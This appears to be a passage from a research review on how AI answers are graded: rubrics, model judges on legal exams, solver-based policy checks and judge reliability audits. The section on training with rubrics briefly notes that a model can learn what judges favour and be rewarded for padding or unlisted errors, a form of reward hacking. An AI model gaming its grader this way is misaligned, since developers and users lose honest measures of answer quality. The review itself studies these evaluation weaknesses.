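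A preference also can't replace a rubric in a compliance check, because it doesn't show which requirement an answer missed and it sets no pass mark. Nagl argues for keeping rubrics as the default in legal assessment because others can check both the standard and how the grader applied it. Pairwise comparison is more useful for choosing between two models whose answers already meet the requirements.

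### Rubrics written by models, and models trained on rubrics

Writing a rubric by hand takes a long time. Physicians spent roughly 8 to 16 hours on each *ClinConsensus* case, and review took another two to four. Some developers therefore have models write the criteria. *GAPS* generates them from medical guidelines, which gives each criterion a source that others can check. But such a rubric can miss anything the guideline leaves out, and the model can misread the guideline.

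The evidence on the quality of generated rubrics is mixed. Yang and colleagues point out that many studies assume a rubric generated from a reference answer is about as informative as one written by an expert. Support for this assumption comes from fields with unusually clear reference answers, and nobody has established it for work where experts disagree about the best answer. Nagl reports that in legal grading, having a model elaborate a rubric lowered the judge's agreement with human graders.

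Developers also use rubrics for training. The model writes an answer, a judge scores it against the criteria, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Yang and colleagues cite two studies that support this approach. Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) found that training on checklists improved instruction-following more than training on a model of human preferences. Gunjal and colleagues (2026) found that in medicine and science, training with rubrics worked better than having a judge give one overall score, whether or not the judge had a reference answer.

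A rubric's omissions matter more when a model is trained on its scores. If extra warnings earn points and an unlisted false statement loses none, training encourages the model to write more but not to remove the false statement. Nagl notes that a system in training can learn what model judges favour and be rewarded for it. The pasted answers in the Abu Dhabi competition showed that people can also raise a score substantially without improving the advice. A developer who trains on rubric scores should therefore test the model on new questions and have experts read each answer in full, looking for errors the rubric doesn't cover.

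## Written legal reasoning marked by examiners

Law examiners read each answer in full and mark the reasoning as well as the result. Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. In 2025, the committee that examines candidates for the Chamber marked three judgments written by language models and failed all of them. A language model used as a grader gave the same judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. A year later, a German study found that a language model grader agreed with law examiners about as well as they agreed with one another, at least on answers written by people.

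### High marks for failed judgments

Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, gave the Chamber's qualifying exam to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model. Candidates have two hours in the written part to write a judgment on a set case. In this case, a public buyer had rejected a company's bid because a document was incomplete. In the official solution, the company wins its appeal because the buyer should have asked it to complete the document under Article 107(2) of the Public Procurement Law. A candidate passes with at least 50 of 100 points and no "cardinal" error, which fails the judgment whatever its total score.

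GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then marked the same three texts. Its instructions contained the scoring criteria, drawn from the committee's documents, and the correct analysis in 12 items. Each cell below gives the committee's mark first and the judge's second:

| Criterion (maximum) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
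| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language and style (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

The marks for logic are hard to compare, because the judge's instructions describe that criterion as the clarity and enforceability of the ruling.

Unlike the human candidates, the models could search statutes and earlier rulings, but the committee gave none of them any points for legal provisions. They applied real provisions to issues those provisions don't govern and cited others that don't exist, such as an Article 514(4). GPT-4.1 "invented a problem not present in the case", and Bielik dated its judgment before the appeal. Claude's ruling was largely correct, but the reasons it gave contradicted one another.

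The judge's marks were close to the committee's only on language. Both gave the same marks for vocabulary and clarity, and for language as a whole the judge gave GPT-4.1 and Claude one point more than the committee did. The committee found GPT-4.1's judgment convincing at first glance but discovered its faults on closer reading.

The judge did detect the central error in Bielik's text, commenting that it relied on Article 107(3), which limits when a bidder may complete its documents, when it should have examined Article 107(2). That was the main legal issue in the case, but the judge called the error a "minor discrepancy" and deducted two points out of 30. The judge had been instructed to mark with a senior judge's critical eye, but its instructions did not mention cardinal errors or specify how many points to deduct for an error.

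The test used only three texts on one case. The committee knew that models had written them, which may have made it harsher, although its members denied this. None of the judgments that the judge marked had passed the committee, so the study cannot show whether the judge would have given a good one a higher score.

Nobody seems to have repeated the test with a newer judge. Nagl's review, which covers work up to 12 October 2026, lists no such study. The best evidence on newer judges comes from German law exams.

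### Applying a rule element by element

German law students learn to solve cases by subsumption, which means applying each element of a rule to the facts. They state the question, define the element, apply it and draw a conclusion. Theft, for example, requires taking a movable object that belongs to someone else with the intention of unlawfully appropriating it. Suppose a guest leaves a restaurant with another guest's umbrella, believing it is her own. A good answer finds that she took someone else's object but lacked the required intention. An answer that defines every element correctly but never mentions her mistake fails to apply the intention requirement to the facts, which is the step that decides the case.

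Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, tested whether a model judge can mark such answers. (Sebastian Nagl, who led this study, also wrote the review.) The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, receives the case, a reference solution and the answer, and scores ten dimensions:

| Dimension | Points |
|---|---|
| Correct result | 20 |
| Legal knowledge: definitions, rules and disputes | 15 |
| Subsumption | 15 |
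| Finding the issues | 10 |
| Choosing the right legal bases and order of examination | 10 |
| Giving difficult issues the most depth | 10 |
| Method: question, definition, application, result | 10 |
| Organisation | 5 |
| Legal language | 3 |
| Formalities, such as how the answer cites rules | 2 |

An answer needs 50 points to pass, and a conversion table turns the total into a grade from 0 to 18. These dimensions are the same for every case, unlike the checklists that experts write for single questions in medicine or finance, and the reference solution supplies the case-specific content. The instructions describe what earns a high, middle or low mark on each dimension. They also forbid points for legal buzzwords that the writer neither defines nor applies.

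To validate the judge, Nagl and colleagues took three solutions to each of 15 cases: one by a person working alone, one by a person with AI help and one by a model. Three reviewers marked every solution without knowing who or what had written it.

| Judge compared with the reviewers' average | 30 solutions by people, half with AI help | 15 solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | .76 | .64 |
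| Kappa for pass or fail | .60 | .40 |
| Average difference, in points of 100 | 10.8 | 13.1 |

The reviewers often disagreed too. The highest and lowest marks for a solution were 23.9 points apart on average. The intraclass correlation was .63 for a single reviewer's marks and .84 for the average of three reviewers' marks.

### How good is .76?

The judge's .76 is not directly comparable with the reviewers' .63, because it is a correlation with the average of three people. If reviewers differ only at random, a fourth reviewer's marks would correlate with that average at about

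$$\sqrt{.63 \times .84} \approx .73$$

On solutions by people, the judge did about as well as another reviewer would, though this comparison is rough because the reviewers' figures cover all 45 solutions. On the 15 solutions by models, the judge reached only .64. The reviewers' own figures on those 15 were .69 and .87, which would put a fourth reviewer at about .77.

A replacement test like the one in the study of AI Act compliance supports the same conclusion. The judge could stand in for three of the five participating reviewers on solutions written by people, but for none of them on solutions written by models. Nagl and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small to establish the first result. The second is a bigger problem for the benchmark, because it uses the judge to rank models.

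GPT-5.4-mini's average mark was within about half a point of the reviewers', but it may still mark very poor answers too high. Human graders gave two solutions by Llama 4 an average of 19.9 points, while GPT-5.4-mini gave all 15 of that model's solutions an average of 37.8. For Qwen3-235B, the averages were 25.5 and 41.9. The human and model averages cover different sets of solutions, so this is only weak evidence. Some other judges that Nagl and colleagues tried were clearly lenient, marking model-written solutions 6 to 18 points higher than the reviewers did.

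A more basic doubt is whether a correlation of this size requires any legal judgment. Nagl and colleagues also compared overlap metrics with the reviewers' average:

| Correlation with the reviewers' average | Solutions by people | Solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| Model judge | .76 | .64 |
| ROUGE | .67 | .68 |
| METEOR, another overlap metric | .71 | .78 |

Both formulas did at least as well as the judge on the 15 solutions written by models, although with so few solutions the differences could be chance. The formulas do far better here than on legal summaries, probably because German case solutions follow a template, so good ones share citations and standard phrases with the reference. Length explains part of the effect. These formulas cannot measure whether a step in the reasoning is valid, so a correlation of .76 does not show that the judge can assess validity.

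### What a marking scheme adds

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a language model's marking improves when it is given the material that human examiners use. Twenty-seven models marked the same student scripts with a minimal prompt, with a marking scheme that assigns points to parts of the answer, with a sample solution, and with both the scheme and the solution. Sixteen scripts came from a timed public-law exam about a city's ban on feeding pigeons, and the other 71 were take-home solutions to a criminal case.

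The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, in which a gap of six grade points counts nine times as much as a gap of two.

| Judge | Exam | Neither | Scheme | Solution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Public law | .576 | .846 | .793 | .911 |
| GPT-5 | Criminal law | .309 | .557 | .392 | .599 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Public law | .568 | .860 | .676 | .884 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Criminal law | .161 | .475 | .430 | .565 |
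| GPT-4o | Public law | .283 | .279 | .409 | .466 |
| GPT-4o | Criminal law | .063 | .114 | .168 | .145 |
| GPT-5.1 | Public law | .596 | .399 | .470 | .361 |
| GPT-5.1 | Criminal law | .181 | .145 | .151 | .086 |

The marking scheme helped GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than the sample solution did, and both together helped most. A sample solution shows a perfect answer but not how many points a partial one deserves. Some of the gain may come from guidance written for human graders, which every prompt except the minimal one also included.

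GPT-5.1 was the clear exception. It started slightly ahead of GPT-5 in public law but got worse with every kind of help, although it is the later model. Legal training did not guarantee good results either. SaulLM-54B, the legal model that detected faulty citations well, reached at most .158 on the public-law scripts.

GPT-5's .911 equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the scheme. However, it is the best result among 27 models on only 16 scripts, all about one case, so luck may have contributed. According to Nagl, the scheme also narrowed the spread between human graders of this exam, from 5.25 grade points without it to 2.94 with it.

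The lower figures in criminal law have several possible causes. Al Zubaer and colleagues think the task was harder because the scripts are more than four times as long and students had months to write them. A legal expert wrote the scheme afterwards, so it may not weight the issues as the original graders did. Nobody measured how well those graders agreed with one another, so it is unclear how far .599 is from the best possible result.

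Marking schemes also help outside Germany. Nagl describes a study in which GPT-5 marked 205 scripts from four final exams at US law schools. Its marks correlated with the professors' grades at .66 to .80 without the professors' rubrics and at .78 to .93 with them. A review of the largest discrepancies found mistakes by both the professors and the model.

### Alternative paths, follow-on errors and fatal errors

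A marking scheme usually assumes that the candidate reasons the same way as the sample solution, but a legal argument can be sound and still differ from it. In an invented exam question worth ten points, with a pass mark of five, a buyer ordered a machine that the seller never delivered. Issue A, worth four points, is whether they made a contract and at what price. Issue B, worth six, is how much the seller owes in damages, and it arises only if there is a contract. The sample solution is that they made a contract for €8,000 and, since a replacement costs €12,000, the seller owes the buyer €4,000.

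| Script | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the sample solution without error | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Denies the contract for defensible reasons and stops | 4 | – | 4 |
| Misreads the price as €9,000 and awards €3,000 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Analyses both issues but orders the buyer to pay the seller | 4 | 4 | 8 |

A candidate can reach a defensible conclusion that the reference answer lacks. For example, issue A may be whether a contract exists, worth 4 marks, and issue B, worth 6, may arise only if one does. A candidate who argues thoroughly that there is no contract has no need to discuss B, yet fails with 4 of 10. Leaving B out of the total gives 4 of 4, which is full marks for less than half of the work. Neither result is fair, so the examiner has to decide how much a thorough argument on A is worth when B does not arise. Alternatively, the examiner can ask candidates to discuss B in case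 the reader disagrees with them on A.

Since two decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court in 1991, German law has barred examiners from marking a defensible solution as wrong if the candidate argues it consistently and with weighty reasons. Examiners may still give it fewer points than a stronger answer.

**An error that follows from an earlier one.** The script with the wrong price loses a point under A. Its damages figure is also wrong, but it follows correctly from that price, so the method under B earns full marks. Taking off another two points for the amount would penalize the candidate twice for one mistake, which German examination law also forbids. A new mistake under B, such as adding the two prices instead of subtracting them, would count separately.

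The rule is harder to apply if a candidate wrongly concludes that there is no contract, for instance by overlooking an email. The candidate then omits all of B because of one error, and the examiner has to decide how many marks to deduct for the omission.

The last script earns 8 points even though its conclusion would make the wrong party pay. That error alone should fail the answer, but adding up points cannot ensure that it does. HealthBench's formula could likewise give a passable score to advice that never mentioned the emergency department. A fatal-error rule, which *BenGER*'s instructions lack, could cap the total at 4. Examiners disagree about which errors are fatal, so the scheme should list them in advance.

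The instructions do cover the other two difficulties. They tell the judge to give comparable points to defensible alternatives and to assess later steps on the basis of the candidate's own earlier result. But the judge may not follow them. Nagl and colleagues found that some of the disagreements between their judge and the reviewers concerned results reached by a different path from the reference answer's.

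Nagl found no study that had tested how an automatic grader of legal answers handles alternative paths or follow-on errors. He suggests testing this by altering real answers in controlled ways. A tester could change an early decision, keep the later steps consistent with it, and check whether the mark falls only as far as the examiner's rule allows.

Tests on failing answers are also scarce, though *BenGER*'s sample included some. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), a benchmark built on the Brazilian bar exam, uses a judge that applies the official point tables and can give partial points for correct but incomplete reasoning. It compared the judge with official scores on only three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed, so the comparison cannot show whether the judge would recognise a script that deserves to fail.

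### When the examiners themselves are divided

Examiners can also disagree about the marking rules. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), 26 models marked essays from the Thai bar exam. They received the question, the official answer and the Bar Council's grading regulation, which human examiners also use. The regulation sorts answers into eight tiers on a scale from 0 to 10.

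According to Nagl's review, three examiners agreed fairly well where the regulation was explicit (Krippendorff's alpha of .75), but their overall alpha was only .36. Where the regulation was silent and the examiners split two to one, 22 of the 26 models gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading. No model reproduced the minority's reading, although it was also defensible.

Suppose two examiners give an essay 7 points and the third, on a stricter but defensible reading, gives it 3. A model judge that awards 7 looks accurate when researchers compare it with the majority. The candidate gets a clear pass, and the score doesn't show that a qualified examiner would have failed the essay. Adding more model judges would probably not help, because most of them would also award about 7. This is a problem for Dussert's proposal to treat disagreement between model judges as a sign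 of legal doubt, because here the models mostly agree even though the doubt is real.

The Thai examiners disagreed about how to mark the same answer, not about an unusual approach to the question, so the study is only indirect evidence of how judges treat alternative solutions. It does show that a judge can agree with most examiners and still miss a legitimate view.

### Why one judge was misled

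The Polish and German results reflect differences in the judges' performance as well as in how it was measured. The Polish judge's totals were 51, 60 and 77 points above the committee's, while *BenGER*'s judge differed from the reviewers by 13.1 points on average even on solutions by models. GPT-4o gave high marks to reasoning that only looked sound, and GPT-5.4-mini did this far less.

The choice of model probably explains much of this. In *GradeLegal*, GPT-4o graded poorly even with a scheme and a sample solution, at .466 and .145, while GPT-5 reached .911 and .599 with the same material. But GPT-5.1's results show that a newer model is not enough by itself.

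The judges' instructions probably mattered too. GPT-4o named the central error in Bielik's text but barely penalised it, so it failed at least partly in weighing errors. *BenGER*'s judge was told what low marks mean and not to give credit for buzzwords. It gave low marks for legal grounding to well-structured solutions that argued from the wrong rules, the same fault the Polish judge let through. That finding comes from the judge's own scores, which human reviewers did not check separately on this point.

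The answers also differed. Models wrote all three Polish texts, and all three deserved to fail. In *BenGER*'s validation set, people wrote two thirds of the answers, and the judge was less accurate on the rest. The judge's .76 is therefore weak evidence of how it would have marked the Polish judgments.

No study has varied the model, the instructions and the answers separately on the same exam. A useful start would be to have a newer model grade the three Polish judgments twice, once with the original instructions and once with a rule on cardinal errors. The test should also include judgments by candidates who passed, because the committee failed all three of these and a model that failed every text would agree with it.

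## Answers checked against rules in formal logic

Law examiners often disagree about whether an argument holds, and a model judge can give high marks to an invalid one. If someone writes the rules in formal logic, a program called a solver can prove whether a conclusion follows from them. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that does this for chatbots that answer questions about a company's policies. It became generally available in August 2025 (AWS, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). An, Bayless and colleagues, most of whom work for AWS, explain how the service works and test it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The solver's proof is exact, but language models translate the policy and the answer into logic, and a mistake in either translation can make the proof worthless.

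### From a policy to a verdict

1. A language model splits the policy into passages and translates each into variables and rules, mostly of the form "if x, then y". A program then merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
2. People review the result. They can read the rules in structured English, run test questions and look at automatic warnings about contradictory rules. This step is optional.
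3. Three language models separately translate the chatbot exchange into premises, which are the facts of the case, and a conclusion. They have to use the policy's variables.
4. The solver compares the conclusion with the rules and premises.

With $M$ for the policy's rules, $P$ for the premises and $C$ for the conclusion, the solver can return four verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
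| Valid | $M \land P \models C$ | The conclusion follows |
| Invalid | $M \land P \models \neg C$ | The conclusion conflicts with the rules |
| Satisfiable | Neither | The conclusion may be true or false |
| Impossible | $M \models \neg P$ | The premises themselves contradict the rules |

By default, all three translations must agree in meaning. If they don't, the service reports an ambiguous translation instead of a verdict. It also returns no verdict if the text is too long or if the policy's variables cannot express it.

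### A leave policy, worked by hand

Take an invented policy: "Employees may take parental leave after twelve months' service unless they are on probation." Let $m$ be the months of service, $p$ mean that the employee is on probation and $e$ that she is entitled to leave. The policy becomes two rules:

$$R_1:\ (m \ge 12 \land \neg p) \Rightarrow e \qquad\qquad R_2:\ (m < 12 \lor p) \Rightarrow \neg e$$

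To test a conclusion, the solver searches for values that fit the rules and premises but make the conclusion false. If none exist, the conclusion follows.

Suppose an employee with 18 months' service, who has finished her probation, asks whether she can take leave. The chatbot replies, "Yes, because you have worked here for 18 months and are no longer on probation." The premises are $m = 18$ and $\neg p$, and the conclusion is $e$. The solver assumes $\neg e$, but $R_1$ makes $e$ true. This contradiction shows that the answer is valid.

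A second employee mentions only her 18 months. The chatbot replies, "Yes, your 18 months of service take you comfortably past the twelve-month requirement, so you can take parental leave." This sounds just as good, but the only premise is $m = 18$, and two sets of values fit the rules:

| $m$ | $p$ | $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | False | True |
| 18 | True | False |

The conclusion can be true or false, so the verdict is "satisfiable". The service returns a scenario for each case, and the difference between them shows which exception is missing from the answer.

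If the second employee had said she was on probation, the same answer would be invalid, but only because someone wrote $R_2$. A similar leave rule in AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* states who is entitled to leave but not who is excluded. With that rule alone, the solver would return "satisfiable" even for an employee who says she is on probation.

The solver also doesn't check whether the premises are true. If the chatbot told the second employee, "You have finished your probation, so you can take leave," without knowing whether the probation was over, the solver would treat the invented fact as a premise and find the answer valid.

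### How many wrong answers passed

An and colleagues built a test set from ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about policy documents, with answers that hold only under certain conditions. They kept 377 correct answers and added 186 that should not pass, most of them made by removing a condition or reversing the claim. The system checked each of the 563 answers three times, for 1,689 decisions. Nobody had reviewed the translations of the policies into formal logic.

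| Checker | Right answers passed, of 1,131 | Wrong answers passed, of 558 | Share of passed answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, three translations agree | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |
| AWS, one translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Three model judges agree | 366 (32.4%) | 30 (5.4%) | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 (55.0%) | 49 (8.8%) | 7.3% |
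| LINC, an earlier solver-based system | 75 (6.6%) | 1 (0.2%) | 1.3% |

The AWS system passed far fewer wrong answers than the model judges did, but also far fewer right ones, so an answer it passed was only slightly less likely to be wrong (5.6% versus 7.3%). That difference could be due to chance, since the ten false passes in three runs may come from as few as four different answers. With only one translation, the solver performed about as well as the three judges, so much of its advantage came from requiring the translations to agree.

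An and colleagues report a "soundness" above 99% as their main result. They define soundness as one minus the share of false passes among all decisions. The checker made 10 false passes in 1,689 decisions, which gives 99.4%. A checker that passed nothing would score 100%, and one that passed everything would score 99% if only 1% of a chatbot's answers were wrong. An and colleagues acknowledge that a checker can raise its score by abstaining, and they also report the share of right answers passed.

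The system left questions open more often than its error count shows. Only five of the 1,689 decisions count as errors, meaning that the system could not translate the text and gave no verdict. It did not pass 1,510 answers, and the published counts do not separate proven conflicts from undecided conclusions and ambiguous translations. An and colleagues consider a low pass rate acceptable because a company can send the remaining answers to a person or have a model revise them.

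Reviewing the rules helped in a case study of an airline's refund policy. After people spent several hours on the review, the system passed 20 of 44 right answers, up from 11, and none of 18 wrong ones, down from two. With so few wrong answers tested, that result is still compatible with the system passing up to 15% of wrong answers. The reviewers had also used some of the test questions while revising the rules.

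Revision by a language model is harder to assess when the same system supplies the feedback and judges the result. This was the case in a test on policies from six businesses, where the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds of rewriting based on the solver's feedback. A rewritten answer could pass because it now states the exception, or because it asserts that the exception doesn't apply to this user.

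### Tax law as a program

The airline study changed the rules but not the model. Tax cases allow a cleaner test of how much correct rules contribute. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, which contains nine edited sections of US tax law and 376 invented cases. In 100 of the cases, the task is to calculate how much tax someone owes.

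*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) compared three ways of solving these 100 cases. In the first, the model answered directly. In the second, it translated both the law and the case into Prolog, a logic programming language. In the third, it translated only the case, used rules that experts had written, and saw five similar cases with expert translations. An answer had to be right to the dollar.

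| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Direct | 76 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | Model translates law and case | 53 | 13 | 34 |
| GPT-5 | Experts' rules | 86 | 9 | 5 |
| o3 | Direct | 56 | 44 | 0 |
| o3 | Model translates law and case | 75 | 15 | 10 |
| o3 | Experts' rules | 81 | 13 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Model translates law and case | 39 | 31 | 30 |
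| GPT-4.1 | Experts' rules | 87 | 8 | 5 |

With the experts' rules, GPT-4.1 went from the worst of the three models to the best. Since those rules were correct, its eight remaining errors must have come from translating the facts. When the models also had to translate the law, only o3 got more cases right than when it answered directly. GPT-5 got fewer cases right but also fewer wrong, because some of its programs failed to run and so gave no answer.

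Researchers can also make a model abstain without using a solver. Jurayj and colleagues had GPT-5 answer each case directly twice and accepted the result only if both attempts agreed. This gave 73 right answers, nine wrong and 18 unanswered. The method produced as many errors as the experts' rules did, but didn't require anyone to encode the law.

Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, extended SARA to 6,232 tasks that also cover airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. Here the model has to translate the rules itself. On the hardest questions, the benefit depended on the subject. The first column below gives accuracy in percent and the others give macro-F1 on a scale of 100, in each case for direct answers and then for programs written without examples:

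| Model | Tax owed | Yes-or-no tax questions | Housing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.9 → 44.0 | 54.0 → 20.2 | 18.4 → 41.2 |
| o3 | 33.5 → 44.4 | 59.5 → 32.3 | 20.8 → 39.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.2 → 21.9 | 70.0 → 43.9 | 32.1 → 45.0 |

The two tax columns cover only 35 and 30 questions, so individual scores are uncertain by about 15 points either way. Still, all three models did worse on the yes-or-no tax questions when they wrote programs.

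Many of the wrong answers came from programs that ran without an error message. Dou and colleagues examined the questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the failures involved the wrong rule. In calculations of tax owed, the most common fault was a wrong fact, such as the person's filing status. The reference programs used for this comparison may also contain faults, because language models generated them and Dou and colleagues kept those that ran and gave the right final answer. On a yes-or-no question, a program with the wrong rule can still give the right answer. People also validated the hard questions, which may have removed some of these faults.

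### Where the guarantee ends

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation "may contain errors". Small errors are easy to overlook. In the leave example in AWS's best practices, a comment describes the rule as covering employees with "12+ months", but the formula requires more than 12. For an employee with exactly 12 months, the check would return "satisfiable" instead of "valid".

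Exceptions are a particular problem because they often appear far from the rule they modify. The airline's policy begins by denying refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later allows them for passengers whom the airline refused to board. The automatic translation turned these into two contradictory rules, so the solver returned "impossible" for a correct answer about denied boarding, which alerted the reviewers. If the translation had dropped the exception, as it might drop probation from the leave policy, the solver would have approved wrong answers and supplied proofs for them. Requiring three translations of the answer to agree would not help, since all three would use the same faulty rules.

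Translating an answer into formal logic can also leave out part of it. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can submit homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If no variable records whether a note is genuine, the check may return "valid".

Even An and colleagues' demonstration depends on how one reads the policy. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. Two Claude models approved that answer because her discounted ticket costs $35.75. The solver found that she could pay $35.34 in total by using $15 of park credit, which costs $9. This total applies the 10% tax to the $32.125 she spends, including the $9 for the credit. If the tax applied to the full fee of $38.125, she would pay $35.94, and the chatbot would be right. The policy taxes the "final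 expense", which could mean either amount.

Terms such as "reasonable" are harder still to translate into logic. Suppose the leave policy also required reasonable notice. A translator could replace this with a number, such as 30 days, but that would add a rule the policy doesn't contain. The translator could instead create a yes-or-no variable for whether the notice was reasonable. A language model would then have to set its value, so the solver's proof, though exact, would depend on the model's opinion.

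Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, measured this limit. They had Claude Opus 4.7 translate four sets of rules into logic once, and smaller models then extracted the facts of each case. With a solver, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, rose from 38% to 100% on airline baggage fees. On workplace conduct rules, where the model has to judge whether behaviour is acceptable, its accuracy rose only from 95% to 96%, and two of the other three models did slightly worse with the solver. On income tax, all four models scored exactly 31% with the solver, although they differed greatly in size. That suggests the errors came from gaps in the translated tax rules, which all four shared, rather than from how the models read the cases.

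An answer that follows logically from the rules can still mislead readers. If a policy grants 16 weeks of leave, "You can take four weeks" follows from it, but most readers would conclude that four is the limit. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that people's inferences differ from logical ones in systematic ways like this. They suggest having language models, which tend to draw the same inferences as people, review the answers the solver approves.

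### Rule engines for dangerous goods

Shipping firms have long used software that avoids both automatic translations. Experts write the segregation rules as code, and the shipper enters the UN number, hazard class and packaging in a form. With this approach, a hand-built Prolog program solved all the cases in SARA. *Factoring Statutory Reasoning as Language Understanding Challenges* (Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2021) points out that experts had to write the code and translate each case. The perfect score was also partly due to the test's design, because the researchers had edited the statutes to remove ambiguity.

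A program with the dangerous goods list in its database should answer nearly all of DGEval's lookup questions, on which language models averaged 55%. It could not answer an open question about procedure unless someone had anticipated the question. If its rules are out of date or the shipper enters the wrong UN number, it can also give a wrong answer that a solver cannot detect.

A system could combine the two approaches by using a language model to fill in the form from the shipper's description and the hand-built engine to apply the rules. This resembles the setup in which GPT-4.1 solved 87 tax cases instead of 48. The shipper would still need to confirm each entry before the engine runs, but checking a UN number against the label on a drum is much easier than checking a page of legal reasoning.

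## Testing the model judge and correcting its scores

Formal logic can check only the rules that someone has translated into it, so a model judge still scores most open answers. The main benchmarks in shipping, medicine, law and finance publish scores from such judges, and experts have checked only a small share of their verdicts. Anyone who uses these scores needs to know how often the judge is wrong, whether it tends to score too high or too low, and how to correct for its errors.

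*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest audit of general-purpose judges. For this audit, 21 models from nine providers made about 541,000 judgments on three standard sets of tasks in March and April 2026.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In all three benchmarks, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. MT-Bench has 2,391 pairs of answers to general requests, which human experts compared and could call a tie. JudgeBench has 350 pairs in subjects such as mathematics and coding, with labels for which answer is objectively correct. RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows nine of the judges, including five that graded answers in expert fields:

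| Judge | Also graded | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | .849 | .511 | .841 | .038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | .848 | .489 | .875 | .004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | .841 | .465 | .283 | .057 |
| GPT-5.4 | Legal Research Bench | .836 | .457 | .606 | .083 |
| GPT-4.1 | HealthBench | .830 | .451 | .487 | .053 |
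| GPT-4o | Polish procurement exam | .832 | .451 | .309 | .045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | DGEval | .825 | .437 | .578 | .125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | – | .810 | .406 | .289 | .192 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | BenGER | .788 | .376 | .372 | .013 |

Every judge's raw agreement on MT-Bench looks high, but kappa is 33.8 to 41.3 points lower. The gap averages 38.6 points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement, which they put at about one third on MT-Bench because there are three possible verdicts. But on that basis, Gemini 3.1 Pro's raw agreement of .849 would give a kappa of

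$$\frac{.849 - .333}{1 - .333} \approx .77$$

instead of the reported .511. The likely reason is that the two figures cover different comparisons. The raw figure leaves out the pairs that the experts called ties, and kappa apparently includes them. A kappa of .511 corresponds to agreement on about 67% of all pairs, so roughly half of the gap comes from ties and half from chance. A published agreement of 85% can therefore flatter a judge twice, by ignoring chance and by leaving out the cases where neither answer is better.

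A judge's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 ranked 17th on the first and fifth on the second. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 ranked near the top on every benchmark. Some of these differences in rank mean little, because the kappas on MT-Bench all lie between .376 and .511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The kappas on JudgeBench are more spread out, from .271 to .875.

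For expert answers, JudgeBench is a better guide than MT-Bench because its labels show which answer is correct rather than which one people liked. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 score almost the same on MT-Bench but .309, .487 and .606 on JudgeBench. A developer who chose judges by MT-Bench would have seen little reason to replace GPT-4o, which gave high marks to the failed Polish judgments.

**Consistency.** Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a judge unaffected by position would choose the first answer half of the time. Position bias is how far the judge's actual rate is from one half. For Qwen 3 8B it was .192, so one position won about 69% of the time. Qwen also had the highest test-retest reliability in the audit, at .992, because it repeated the same biased verdicts on every run. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of .988 and a position bias of .125.

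The high consistency is also partly due to the temperature of 0 used in all runs, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output. Earlier studies cited by Norman and colleagues found that judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at that temperature but as few as 70% at a temperature of 1.

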